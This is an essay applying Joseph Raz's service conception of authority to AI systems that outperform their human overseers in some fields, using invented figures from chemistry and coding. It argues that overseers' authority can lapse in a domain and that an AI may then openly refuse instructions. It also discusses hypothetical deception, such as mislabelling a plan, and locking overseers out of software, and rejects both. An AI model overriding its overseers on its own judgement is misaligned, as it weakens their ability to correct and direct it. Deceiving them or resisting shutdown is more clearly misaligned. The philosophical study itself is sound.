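# Partial lapse of human authority over AI systems with uneven competence

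## The service conception of authority and AI oversight

Authority, in moral and political philosophy, is the standing to give others directives that they have a duty to follow. A judge has it over the parties to a lawsuit, and governments claim it over their citizens. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1939–2022) held that one party has authority over another only where following the first party's directives helps the second act on reasons that already apply to it. On this view, someone can have authority over another person in some fields but not others. A partial lapse occurs when they lose authority in one field but keep it elsewhere. This has become a practical matter because some AI systems now outperform their human supervisors in fields such as programming or chemistry, though not necessarily in every field.

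An AI system might write code and plan chemical syntheses for a human research team. The team wants a compound that can be made by two routes, and the lead chemist tells the system to plan the first. The system judges the second route better because it has fewer steps and a higher yield. It explains this to the chemist, but she does not change her mind. Does the system have reason to comply?

### Authority, expertise and power

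Perhaps her instruction matters because she is likely to be right. If an experienced chemist prefers the first route, that is evidence about the routes, and the system should revise its estimate. In that case the chemist is a theoretical authority, someone whose judgement is a reason to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a doctor's diagnosis. A practical authority, by contrast, gives reasons for action. If the chemist has practical authority, her instruction settles what the system should do even if it doesn't change the system's estimate of the yield.

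Some philosophers, unlike Raz, doubt that practical authority exists. Heidi Hurd has argued that the idea is incoherent, and that political authorities are at best theoretical authorities about the duties people already have. If Hurd is right, the question about the synthesis is just who is the better chemist.

An AI system can have theoretical authority over a person who has practical authority over it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that some AI systems are epistemic (that is, theoretical) authorities for their users, because they are demonstrably reliable and know more. It holds that users should weigh the systems' outputs as part of their total evidence rather than let them replace their own reasons for belief, in part because this keeps people engaged and slows the decay of their expertise. Either approach concerns what to believe, so the chemist could accept every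 figure in the system's yield forecast and still choose the route.

The team's ability to switch the system off gives the team power over it, but does not by itself give the team authority in Raz's sense. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that this kind of authority makes the command itself a reason to act, whatever further reason a threat of punishment may add. General obedience is not enough for legitimate authority either. A government has what philosophers call de facto authority if it keeps order and its subjects mostly obey it because many of them believe it has a right to rule, but that belief may be false.

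The difference between authority and power matters for AI because a system that complies only because of what the team would otherwise do to it has no reason to comply when nobody is watching. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a gap between two research communities on this point. Work on software permissions assumes an agent that goes along with correctly placed controls, while AI safety research deals with agents that can reason about their constraints and may comply only when monitored.

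If the chemist has practical authority, her instruction binds the system because it comes from her. If she had chosen the second route, that instruction would have bound the system just as well. Philosophers call the reasons such instructions give "content-independent". These reasons make authority look suspicious because it is unclear why anyone's say-so should create a duty.

### Raz's account

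Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that a rational person has a duty to act on their own assessment of right and wrong every time, so anyone who does a thing because an authority commanded it has failed in that duty. Raz developed a reply in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and returned to it two decades later in *The Problem of Authority*, which described the puzzle as how it could be justified to subject one's will to another's. Raz argued that people sometimes act better, by their own reasons, when they follow someone else's directives than when they decide each case for themselves. In those cases, following the directives is a sensible use of one's judgement. Raz called this the service conception because an authority earns its position by serving its subjects.

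Raz's own example was an arbitrator. Suppose a firm wants a refund for a late delivery and its supplier refuses. They take the dispute to an arbitrator, who orders the supplier to pay.

According to the *dependence thesis*, directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them and that bear on what those people should do in the circumstances. The arbitrator should therefore base the decision on the terms of the contract and the harm the delay caused, not on a personal wish to see more money go to the buyer's home town.

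The arbitrator's decision then replaces the reasons it rests on, which is called *pre-emption*. The supplier cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the delay was short, because the arbitrator has already considered how long it was, and the supplier would be counting it twice. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) recounts that Raz compared this situation to *res judicata*, the legal doctrine that the same parties may not reopen a matter that a competent court has decided.

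Raz analysed pre-emption using a concept from his earlier work, the *exclusionary reason*, which is a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons. A binding directive supplies both an ordinary reason to do what it requires and an exclusionary reason. Ordinary reasons compete by weight, but an exclusionary reason defeats its competitors, in Raz's phrase, "not by weight but by kind". It can therefore set aside even a very weighty reason within its scope, but, as Placani stresses, it does not exclude even the most trivial reason outside that scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a workplace manager whose instructions exclude the objection that some other activity would be more efficient, but may well not exclude the objection that the assigned activity is dangerous or immoral.

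For Raz, an exclusionary reason bars the subject only from acting on the excluded reasons, not from thinking about them. The supplier may go on believing, and saying, that the award was a mistake. Likewise, if the chemist's instruction binds, the system can no longer plan the second route on the ground of its higher yield, but it can keep its opinion about yields and state it when she asks. If it discovers that the first route gives off a toxic gas that nobody had foreseen, her choice between two yields very likely did not cover that consideration.

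Raz's test for whether an arbitrator, or anyone else, has this sort of standing is the *normal justification thesis*. Under this thesis, the usual way to show that one party has authority over another is to show that the subject will probably conform better to the reasons that apply to it by accepting the party's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The directives themselves do not count among the reasons, because that would make the test circular. Since the test compares a policy of following directives with a policy of judging for oneself, a mistaken award can still be binding.

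An example with invented figures shows why Raz wanted directives to replace a subject's own weighing. Suppose the arbitrator gets 80 per cent of such yes-or-no disputes right, the supplier, judging its own case, gets 60 per cent right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 44 per cent of cases. In 32 per cent only the arbitrator is right (0.8 × 0.4), and in 12 per cent only the supplier is right (0.2 × 0.6). So when the supplier thinks the arbitrator is wrong, the arbitrator is right in 32 cases out of 44, or nearly three times in four. A supplier that obeys only the awards it agrees with will be right 60 per cent of the time, the same as if it had no arbitrator.

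The figures assume that the supplier cannot tell its good judgements from its bad ones. Sometimes it can. Critics such as Hurd object that if a subject should disobey badly wrong directives, it has to check how wrong each directive is, which is the deliberation pre-emption was supposed to spare it. Raz's main answer was that subjects should look out only for clear mistakes and obey despite any others. An arbitrator makes a clear mistake by adding up the invoices incorrectly, but not by taking a stricter view of lateness than the supplier would like. This answer seems workable for an arbitrator, but it is harder to apply when the subject is so much more capable than the authority that many mistakes look clear to it.

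There is one further condition. By the *independence condition*, authority holds only on matters where it is more important to act correctly than to decide for oneself. A panel of government psychologists might direct a man towards better friendships than he would find alone, and it would still be better for him to choose his own friends. A dispute over a late delivery is not like that, and neither firm loses anything precious by letting someone else settle it. (In the 2006 article Raz added a knowability condition, that subjects must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate.)

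### Is better judgement enough?

Many readers have felt that the service conception is missing something. As the full title of Himma's (2007) paper *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* puts it, being smarter gives nobody a right to tell others what to do. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following the adviser's instructions than by picking investments alone. The normal justification thesis therefore appears to give the adviser authority, yet the adviser has no standing to demand obedience, and a client who ignores the instructions has wronged nobody. Raz replied that a duty to follow directives need not come with a matching right for whoever issues them. A Razian might also say that the adviser only makes conditional recommendations, or that the independence condition protects the client's choice.

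In Thomas Christiano's example, the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he will run it worse than anyone else they could find. He best serves his reasons for slowing production by following their orders, so the thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which cannot be right. One repair, from Nathan Adams, adds that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have reason to do.

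These objections have some force against the claim that better judgement is *sufficient* for authority. If they succeed, an AI system that is better than the team at chemistry does not thereby acquire a right to command the team, which is a welcome result. But the argument that human authority over the system lapses depends on the claim that better conformity to reasons is *necessary* for authority, and the examples of the adviser and George's factory do not count against that claim. Kirby reads Raz as holding the necessity claim with few exceptions. On this reading, consent to an authority, or respect for it, can make the authority justified only where it already falls just short of justification. Those who reject the necessity claim usually hold one of the rival accounts, on which authority comes from the consent of its subjects or from fair democratic procedure.

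### Instructing, correcting and stopping AI systems

An AI system's overseers are the people and institutions with the right to instruct, correct and stop it, together with the tools they use to do so. In the example, they are the lead chemist, her team and anyone else who can change the system's permissions or shut it down. Instructing the system means telling it what to plan. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that a system may also need correction because of errors in its beliefs, objective or behaviour, and that more capable systems may resist being corrected.

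A system that does not resist is usually called *corrigible*. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports the definition given by Nate Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible agent cooperates with corrective interventions, including shutdown and changes to its goals, despite having incentives to resist them. For a user to stay in control, Carey and Everitt require that the system fully follow the user's instructions and not inappropriately influence the user's decision to disengage it. The second requirement is needed because a system that obeys every order to stop but talks its overseers out of ever giving one is not under their control. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting a formal version of these requirements, "shutdown instructability", shuts down appropriately, preserves the human's autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

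Corrigibility is easily confused with authority in Raz's sense. Corrigibility is a disposition to go along with correction, whether or not the overseers are wise, while authority concerns whether the system has good reason to go along. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, discuss deference to humans, in which a system leaves a decision to people even when it believes it understands the matter better, much as a doctor may leave a decision about treatment to the patient. Engineers might try to build in such deference as a fixed habit. If the system instead defers because it has concluded that it does better by deferring, its deference could end if that conclusion changed.

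### Where the trouble starts

In the example of the two synthesis routes, the chemist chooses correctly in 80 per cent of such cases and the system in 60, so the same arithmetic applies as in the arbitrator example, and the system should do as she directs. If the system improves to 90 per cent, the two will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the system will be right in 18 of those. Treating her directives as binding would then lower its accuracy from 90 per cent to 80. The reasoning that supported pre-emption now counts against it, and if her authority rested only on the quality of her choices, she no longer has authority over the choice of route.

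A human overseer may still have authority over other matters. The figures for synthesis routes don't show whether the system is also the better judge of which compound is worth making or how much risk the team should run. If the system defers because its overseers have better judgement, its reason to defer weakens field by field as its own judgement improves.

Authority seldom rests only on the quality of individual choices, however. Raz thought that the ability to secure coordination was a major factor, if not the main one, in the legitimacy of political authorities. In a laboratory, once colleagues have ordered reagents and booked instruments for one route, an AI system that plans another may serve the team worse even though its chemistry is better. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys can still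 have reason to obey, because she wants the club to run well and it runs better with a board in charge of such things. An AI system can therefore become more skilled than its overseers before it would do better to ignore them.

All of this assumes that the service conception can apply to an AI system. Raz wrote about human subjects. Applying his account to AI requires assuming that the system can respond to reasons, at least in the sense that it can take a consideration into account and act on it. If it cannot, a directive has nothing to pre-empt, and the remaining question is how to build the machine.

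Whether the chemist has authority over the system also depends on which reasons apply to the system. If its only reason were to maximise yield, and it forecast yields better than the chemist, the chemist would have no authority over it on that question. An assistant to a research team presumably has other reasons. It owes the team honesty about what it is doing and some regard for the fact that its members will breathe the fumes and answer for the results. These duties count in the comparison, although a duty to obey the chemist does not, because the normal justification thesis excludes the authority's own directives. A system that overrides the chemist for a few points of yield may therefore do worse by its own reasons, however good its chemistry.

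## Authority over some matters and not others

The chemist may lose her authority over synthesis routes when the AI system becomes better at them than she is, but her authority over the budget or the fire rules need not change. Under the normal justification thesis, authority depends on who the subject is and what the directives concern. It can also change over time, because people learn and forget. A government may have authority over a pharmacy student on drug safety this year but not ten years later.

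### The pharmacologist and the river

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, and that a villager who has always lived beside a river may not be subject to it on how to navigate and look after that river. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, imagines that the pharmacologist has a rare illness and is deciding whether to take a drug that the law forbids. She should think the question through herself because she knows a great deal about such drugs. She should defer on most other matters that the law covers, because she knows no more about them than anyone else. The villager's case also shows that someone can be competent without a qualification, and can be free of authority on a matter as narrow as a single river.

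The examples are part of Raz's answer to philosophical anarchists, who hold that no state has the general right to obedience that states claim. Some of them, such as A. John Simmons, argue that this right would require each citizen's consent, which few citizens have given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thought that states claim to displace every reason their citizens have, except those the law itself allows for, and he doubted that states have authority that wide. A state may still have authority over many people on many matters. The pharmacologist is a counterexample to the government's claim, and to that extent the anarchists are right. But it does not follow that the government has no authority over her, since she still ought to defer to it on building standards.

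Much like the state, a company that claims the right to direct everything its AI system does may be claiming too much authority, but the system may still have good reason to follow most of the company's instructions.

This will not satisfy every anarchist. Someone who thinks authority requires consent can object that people may do better under a rule without having agreed to it. Wolff objected to all obedience, however narrow the field, because he thought people must always act on their own moral assessment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two answers to him. One accepts the duty to think for oneself and adds that people can fulfil it by deciding, on reflection, to defer. The other rejects the duty and allows that people can act well on reasons only the authority has thought of, if following the authority reliably connects them with those reasons.

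### What a lapse is

An overseer's authority over an AI system lapses in a domain when the conditions that justified it there stop holding, so that new directives in that domain no longer replace the system's own weighing of the reasons. The lapse is partial if the overseer keeps authority in at least one other domain. On this definition, if a system could play chess better than its makers from the day they switched it on, their authority over its chess moves never lapsed, because they never had any. The definition doesn't require anyone to announce or notice the lapse.

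A lapse takes away the pre-emptive force of the chemist's instructions, but her opinion is still evidence. Suppose the system now picks the better of two routes 90 per cent of the time overall, but in one difficult case it is only 60 per cent confident that the second route is better. The chemist, who is right 80 per cent of the time, prefers the first. If she is as reliable on difficult cases as on easy ones, and her errors are independent of the system's, the system should give the first route a probability of about 73 per cent and plan it. It would be following her as an expert, and would still plan the second route if it had started out 95 per cent confident in it.

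Himma thinks people should treat most directives this way anyway. In his view, people don't need to surrender a decision to an authority if they can benefit from its knowledge by giving its directives great weight. He points to patients with serious illnesses who check their doctors' advice against recent research. He makes an exception when the gap in ability is so wide that second-guessing the authority would be dangerous.

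Several other things can look like a lapse from the outside. The simplest is an ordinary mistake, since a wrong instruction can bind just as a mistaken award from the arbitrator does. A lapse concerns the whole run of cases, so a single bad instruction is weak evidence of one. (People without general expertise do sometimes have special information about one case, which Quigley calls accidental expertise.)

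A binding instruction can also be outweighed by a reason it was never meant to cover. The chemist tells the system to finish a plan by noon. At eleven a freezer alarm goes off, and the system spends half an hour finding someone to move the samples. Her instruction remains binding throughout, so the system should return to the plan once the samples are safe. If her authority had lapsed, the system would have no binding instruction to return to.

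Revocation also differs from a lapse because somebody decides on it. If the director of the institute takes the chemist off the project on Monday, the chemist's authority over it ends that day, even if she is the best chemist in the building. Nobody decides that authority will lapse, and there is often no clear date when it does.

Finally, a lapse of authority differs from rebellion, which is something the subject does. A system that defies instructions that still bind it is rebelling, even though no authority has lapsed. A system might also keep obeying for years after its overseers' authority had lapsed.

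### Does the AI system gain authority over its overseers?

The chemist can lose authority over the system without the system acquiring authority over her. At some point, each may choose correctly 80 per cent of the time. If only accuracy matters, neither would then do better by obeying the other, so neither has authority over the other.

When the system reaches 90 per cent, however, the chemist would choose better routes by following it, and the normal justification thesis seems to give it authority over her. Darwall's example of a financial adviser, quoted in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011), raises the same problem and rules out the easy answers to it. Darwall imagines saving for his own retirement for reasons of prudence that don't depend on any duty to provide for himself or anyone else. He has no sufficient reason against deferring to the adviser, and he stipulates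 that he would do better by treating her instructions as orders rather than just advice. He still thinks she has no authority over him.

Raz agreed that the financial expert has no authority, but he denied that she satisfies his thesis. Once Darwall hears which fund she recommends, and believes her because she is an expert, he knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so an order would add nothing. McBride draws two principles from this reply. First, the thesis is not met on a specific matter if the instruction itself leaves both parties with the same knowledge of it. Second, a person has authority only if the subject can know that this person knows better. If the reply works, an AI system that forecasts yields better than the chemist is an excellent adviser, but once it has told her which route is better and she believes it, a command would add nothing.

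But the reply applies equally well when the human is the expert, which Raz may not have wanted. When the chemist was right 80 per cent of the time and the system 60, the system could infer from her choice that the first route was probably better. It would then have the same information she had about which route to take. On Raz's reasoning, her skill gave her only theoretical authority over the system. When the system becomes more accurate than she is, it loses a reason to believe her, and her practical authority, if she has any, must rest on something other than skill. Raz's examples of other grounds were coordination and drawing precise boundaries where the underlying reasons leave them vague. In those cases the instruction helps to make an action right that was not right before.

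Star and Delmas (2011) discuss a version of this difficulty in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*. If Raz requires subjects to know too little, it becomes implausible that anyone has practical authority over them, and if he requires them to know too much, only expertise about what to believe remains. A partial answer is that people do not always act on what they have learned. Raz included bias and weak resolve among his reasons for accepting direction, and someone who agrees with the adviser but never invests might still do better under orders. How far an AI system has such failings is an empirical question.

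Himma attacks the inference from expertise to authority more directly, by imagining an adviser who is never wrong about what morality requires and always directs people to do it. We should do everything this adviser directs, but only because it is right. The adviser's direction adds no further duty. If infallibility cannot create a duty to obey, neither can 90 per cent accuracy on synthesis routes.

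His other thought experiment concerns two countries. The officials of Coercia make laws that always match what people have reason to do, but they regard their subjects as an inferior race and ignore everything they say. The officials of Consentia are no wiser than their citizens, but the citizens elect them, can remove them, and get a genuine hearing from them. If the normal justification thesis is read as a sufficient condition of legitimacy, it implies that Coercia's officials have legitimate authority and does not settle whether Consentia's do. Himma thinks this is plainly backwards.

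Tucker (2012), in *The Limits of Razian Authority*, thinks that the service conception can reply on the subject matter of laws, because Raz limited the matters that an authority may regulate, though reluctantly and equivocally. Tucker finds more force in Scott Hershovitz's objection that the thesis fails to deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. In *The Role of Authority*, Hershovitz instead looks at the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent, and asks whether the practices that contain those roles are justified. On that approach, an assistant who becomes the best cook in the kitchen is still not the chef. An AI system that became the most competent member of a laboratory would likewise not be in charge of it, unless the laboratory had good reason to reorganise itself.

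Some philosophers would not rule out authority for machines. Darwall offers, as another absurdity, an alarm clock with a commanding recorded voice, whose owner would do better by treating what it says as orders. Star and Delmas side with Raz and are willing to consider that even the clock has practical authority, in a thin sense that includes no right to blame the owner for ignoring it. They add that a stranger who has secretly gathered accurate information about your life has no authority to redirect it, while a coach you hired to do the same may have some, and that Raz can explain the difference by your well-grounded trust in the coach. An AI system might therefore acquire a thin sort of authority over people who had good evidence of its reliability, on matters where deciding for themselves was not more important. This would need a separate argument, because the lapse of the chemist's authority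 does not establish it.

### May the AI system resist or deceive?

Suppose the chemist's authority over routes has lapsed and she tells the system to plan the first route anyway. The system might openly refuse and explain why. It might instead plan the second route and label it as the first, or lock her out of the planning software. The lapse supports only the open refusal.

Political philosophers distinguish a duty to obey from a duty not to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of foreign powers, which owe a legitimate state no obedience but must not interfere with what it does. Some philosophers, including William Edmundson, hold that legitimate authority involves only a duty not to interfere. If they are right, the end of a duty to obey would not show that authority had ended.

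If the system refuses openly, the chemist can still give the job to a colleague, change the system's settings or stop it. Mislabelling the plan takes that decision away from her and leads her to order reagents for a route nobody will use. Most of the reasons against mislabelling don't depend on her skill at choosing routes. If Raz is right, the pharmacologist may decide for herself whether to take the forbidden drug, but her expertise doesn't entitle her to forge a prescription or deceive her patients about what they are taking.

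The chemist also keeps authority over other matters, such as who works on the project and what runs on the laboratory's computers. Locking her out of the software would interfere with that authority, which has not lapsed. People may also be justified in using force where they have no authority. Star and Delmas report an example of Raz's in which someone knocks out people with a dangerous disease and locks them up to protect the public. This may be the right thing to do, but it isn't an exercise of authority over them. A research team could likewise be justified in stopping a system that had no duty to obey them. Stopping it would be easier to justify while nobody is sure how competent the system is.

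Himma would disagree with part of this. He argues that enforcing a rule against someone is permissible only if they are culpable for breaking it, and that they can be culpable only if they were obligated to follow it. If so, a team could not justly punish a system for ignoring an instruction that no longer bound it. But Himma distinguishes punishment from correction. Parents may use coercion to teach a child who is too young to be accountable, and he does not count that as punishment. Retraining an AI system or switching it off seems more like correction than like a prison sentence, so his principle gives the system little justification for resisting either.

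The duty not to interfere has limits, and it would hardly protect a chemist who was using the laboratory to make a nerve agent. But the system's reason to obstruct her would be what she was doing, and it would have the same reason even if she were a much better chemist than the system.

### Coordination as a reason to comply

Even an expert has a reason to follow a common rule when other people rely on it. A traffic engineer may be convinced that everyone would be safer driving on the left, but she still has to drive on the right where everyone else does. Similarly, if the pharmacologist's hospital writes doses on labels in a format she finds confusing, she should use it anyway, because the nurses who read the labels expect it. She may be right that another format is better, and she can tell the hospital so, but switching to it on her own would make errors more likely.

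In a hypothetical example, a team and an AI system exchange data every day, and each can use an old format or a new one. Their joint work is worth 8 if both use the old format, 10 if both use the new one, and 3 if they use different formats. The head of the team chooses the old format. If the system is certain that the team will comply, it gets 8 by complying and 3 by switching. It would still get 3 by switching even if the work were worth 1,000 when both used the new format, so its superior knowledge of formats makes no difference.

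Suppose the system is uncertain, and let *p* be the probability that the team uses the old format. The old format is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) to the system, and the new one 3*p* + 10(1 − *p*). Complying is better when *p* is above 7/12, or about 58 per cent. An instruction from someone people usually follow will normally raise *p* well above that.

This reason to comply is stronger the more other people rely on the rule. It is strong for shared data formats and instrument bookings, and close to zero for the order in which the system runs its private calculations. It does not weaken merely because the system becomes better at chemistry.

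Quigley argues that coordination alone never gives anyone authority, including the head of the team. A tyrant can coordinate people by threatening them, and a regime with an effective ideology can get citizens to cooperate freely for evil ends, yet neither has authority. Coordination can also arise without any authority, as when a gang imposes some order on a neighbourhood. In his view, any reason people have to join in is an ordinary one that depends on what they expect others to do. He adds that the benefits of coordination go to everyone, whereas authority on Raz's account differs from person to person, so a theory that relied mainly on coordination would be closer to Hobbes than to Raz. He concludes that a political authority also needs knowledge, without which the state is "a blunt coercive instrument".

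If Quigley is right, and his point carries over from states to laboratories, the chemist's authority could lapse even where everyone still relies on her decisions. But the tyrant example does not seem to me to settle the matter. A defender of the service conception can reply that the normal justification thesis counts only reasons that really apply to the subjects, and nobody has a reason to help persecute a minority, however well organised the persecution is. The example therefore shows that coordination must serve worthwhile ends, but not that the coordinator must know more than each subject about the matter in hand. A roads office that knew no more about driving than the drivers would still do them a service by tossing a coin to choose which side of the road everyone drives on.

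Somebody has to know when coordination is needed, and Raz counted this among the things an authority may judge better than its subjects. The chemist may have this skill, which is different from skill in chemistry, because she knows who is on leave, which deliveries are late and what her colleagues have promised to other groups. An AI system could surpass her at planning syntheses long before it knew any of that.

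A harder objection is that coordination provides the wrong sort of reason. Himma says that a driver on the wrong side of the road does wrong by endangering people who rely on the rule, and that who issued the rule matters only insofar as people follow that source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Leslie Green, and Raz himself, made the related point that the good secured by collective efforts in general seems to give people an ordinary reason to contribute, which is weighed against other reasons. A defender of pre-emption can answer that a rule coordinates people best when nobody reopens it case by case, since each person can then safely assume that the others will comply. Even if that answer fails, the AI system still has a reason to comply, often a weighty one, though it would have to weigh that reason itself.

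### Many copies of one system

A company may run hundreds of copies of one AI system, each working with a different human team, and this changes a familiar problem about collective effort. Christopher Wellman points out that one citizen's obedience usually has no discernible effect on whether the state can do its job, so it is unclear why any one citizen must contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two answers. The first, Wellman's, is that people who benefit from a reasonably just scheme owe it their fair share. Robert Nozick objected with the example of a neighbourhood whose residents take turns entertaining everyone over a loudspeaker, where someone who merely hears the broadcasts does not owe a day's work. The second answer is that people must do their part in schemes that serve the most urgent moral ends, even if their own part makes no difference.

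Neither fits an AI system in a laboratory very well. It is unclear whether the system benefits from the laboratory's rules in the way that fairness requires, and few of those rules serve urgent moral ends. But copies of one system have a simpler reason to comply, because their contributions may not be negligible. Copies with the same training and similar information will tend to reach the same conclusion. Suppose 400 teams, each with its own copy, share a limited supply of solvent, with a quota for each team. One copy works out that ordering 5 per cent above its quota would help its team and that nobody else would notice. If all 400 copies reason alike, their extra orders will add up to the quotas of 20 teams. Each copy should therefore consider what would happen if every copy in its position did the same.

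The copies still need human direction even if they are similar enough to predict what the others will do. They could all move to the better data format without an instruction from anyone, but they would then be out of step with the people they work with. A technician who moves between laboratories, or a chemist who opens last month's files, relies on the format that the teams agreed on and has no way of knowing that 400 copies have dropped it. The copies can recommend the new format to whoever sets the standard, and if that person accepts it, the teams and the copies can change over on the same day.

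## Where one domain ends and another begins

Overseers can lose authority in one domain and keep it in another only if decisions can be sorted into domains. Synthesis routes and fire rules are easy to tell apart. Sorting is harder within a single kind of work, where two reasonable ways of sorting the same decisions can lead to opposite conclusions about whether authority has lapsed.

### One thousand coding decisions

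Suppose the AI system also writes the software in which the research team stores its results, including the health records of volunteers who have tested the team's compounds. Over a year, the system and its overseers each answer the same 1,000 coding questions, and an outside reviewer later determines which answers were right. Most of the questions are routine, such as how to sort a table, but 100 involve private data, such as whether an error log may contain a volunteer's date of birth. In 20 of those 100, the system has information that its overseers lack. For instance, it has read an old file showing that the volunteers' supposedly anonymous codes contain their initials. The figures are invented.

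| Decisions | Number | System right | Overseers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 873 (97%) | 792 (88%) |
| Private data, system has special information | 20 | 19 (95%) | 12 (60%) |
| Private data, no special information | 80 | 51 (63.75%) | 73 (91.25%) |
| All private data | 100 | 70 (70%) | 85 (85%) |
| All coding | 1,000 | 943 (94.3%) | 877 (87.7%) |

If coding is one domain and only accuracy matters, the overseers lose authority over all of it, because the system is more accurate, by 94.3 per cent to 87.7. If private data is a separate domain, the lapse is only partial, because the overseers keep authority there, where they lead by 85 to 70. If the cases with special information are also a separate domain, the overseers lose authority over those 20 decisions but keep it over the other 80, where their lead is even larger.

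Sorting decisions into finer groups produces more right answers. Letting the system decide everything gives 943 right answers, and leaving the private data to the overseers gives 958. Giving the system the 20 special cases as well brings the total to 965. But this works only if someone can tell which group a decision belongs to before making it. The system would be perfectly accurate on a group made up of all the decisions it gets right, but nobody could use that group to choose who should decide, because identifying its members requires already knowing the answers.

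The result for coding as a whole also depends on the mix of work. The system leads by 9 points on routine decisions and trails by 15 on decisions about private data, so the overseers would lead overall if private data made up more than 37.5 per cent of the decisions. Two teams could have the same skills and the same system, and one could keep its authority over coding while the other lost it, only because the first handled more health records. This is a good reason to think that coding is the wrong unit for deciding who has authority.

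Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Working alone, the system makes 27 routine mistakes and 30 about private data, while the overseers make 108 routine mistakes and 15 about private data. If a mistake about private data does more than 5.4 times as much harm as a routine one, the overseers do better even across the whole thousand. Severity matters because the normal justification thesis is about how well the subject conforms to its reasons, and some of those reasons matter more than others.

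### The generality problem

Philosophers of knowledge have a similar difficulty with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out this difficulty in 1998 and called it the generality problem. In their example, someone looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree outside. This process is an instance of seeing, but also of telling trees apart by the shape of their leaves and of identifying something through glass. These types of process are not equally reliable, so the reliabilist must say which type counts. Conee and Feldman argued that a solution would need to pick the type in a principled way, give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and stay true to the spirit of reliabilism, and that no reliabilist had found one.

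The service conception has the same problem because the normal justification thesis compares two policies over a set of cases, and any one directive belongs to many such sets. For example, "Keep birth dates out of the error log" is a directive about coding, private data, logs, and this team's volunteers.

In probability theory this is the reference class problem. A woman's chance of living to 90 depends on whether one counts her among women, smokers or retired swimmers. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. By that rule, private data is a better domain than coding, since a hundred decisions are enough to reveal a large difference in skill. Twenty decisions are hardly enough, because an overseer whose true accuracy is 75 per cent will get 12 or fewer out of 20 right about one time in ten, so a score of 60 per cent could easily be bad luck.

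The problem seems less damaging for authority than for reliabilism. A theory of justified belief needs the correct type for every belief, whereas a research team needs only a sorting that works well enough, and it can revise the sorting later. What it shouldn't do is choose the sorting after seeing the results, since almost anyone can find some category in which they come out ahead. (Who may draw the line is a separate question.)

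### Accidental expertise

Quigley raises a more serious challenge, arguing that the service conception needs domains people can identify in advance and that no such domains exist.

The argument starts from three of Raz's claims about authority. First, authority is piecemeal, so a pharmacologist can be free of it on drugs but bound by it on buildings. Second, it is exclusionary, which means it replaces people's own weighing of reasons instead of adding to it. Third, it has to be usable in deliberation, because it can't help people who don't know where it holds.

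Quigley then adds accidental expertise. A law has to be simple if large numbers of people are to follow it together, so it will fit some cases badly, and someone with no training in the field may happen to know that theirs is one of them. This knowledge varies from case to case, so no list of domains drawn up beforehand can capture it. People therefore have to work out in each case whether a directive binds them, which means considering how good their information is and what it implies about the action. But an exclusionary reason was meant to replace this deliberation. Quigley concludes that authority cannot have all three features, and gives up exclusion.

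One supporting case is set in a pandemic. The government has banned travel between districts. Waivers are slow and hard to get, which is reasonable because selfish people would exploit an easier system. A man has a relative in another district who is ill with something unrelated and isn't getting proper care. He could help without giving up much. He has no special knowledge of pandemics, and the policy isn't a mistake. The relative might live only a few streets away, across a boundary that had to be drawn somewhere. Quigley thinks the man should clearly go.

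In the other case, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised early in 2020 that masks were useful only for medical staff and people with known or suspected COVID-19. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, pointed out in the *New York Times* that this made little sense. If masks protected uninfected doctors and nurses, they would presumably protect others too, and a fear of shortages explained the advice better. The CDC changed its position in April. A person with a weak immune system would have done better to think for themselves about masks that spring. But the mistake was a poor reason to distrust the CDC about vaccines later, which suggests that the domain in which it had failed was much narrower than "public health".

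The travel case seems stronger to me because the travel ban was an order, whereas the CDC mostly gave advice, which people may weigh anyway. A defender of Raz might reply that the ban never covered the duty to care for a sick relative, just as the chemist's choice between two yields never covered a toxic gas. But a government that sets up a waiver system has evidently considered people with good reasons to travel.

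A case like this could easily arise in the laboratory. Suppose the team gives the AI system a sensible rule to delete each volunteer's detailed records after 90 days. On the ninetieth day, the system is about to delete a set of records when it finds an odd blood result and a calendar entry showing that a doctor is coming to look at it the next morning. The overseers may know more than the system about how long to keep health records in general, but the system has information suggesting that this set is still needed.

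### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz's exception for clear mistakes does not extend to mistakes that are merely large. He illustrated the difference with a sum of thirty numbers. If only one of them has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total must be wrong, though perhaps by very little. Another total might be off by thousands, and nobody would notice without redoing the sum.

This gives the AI system some guidance. If the chemist tells it to send the volunteers' records to an address with an obvious typo, the system can see the mistake without reconsidering how the team shares data. Publishing a table of the volunteers' ages, postcodes and diagnoses might be a far greater mistake, because a reader could combine the columns to identify people, but seeing that takes some work.

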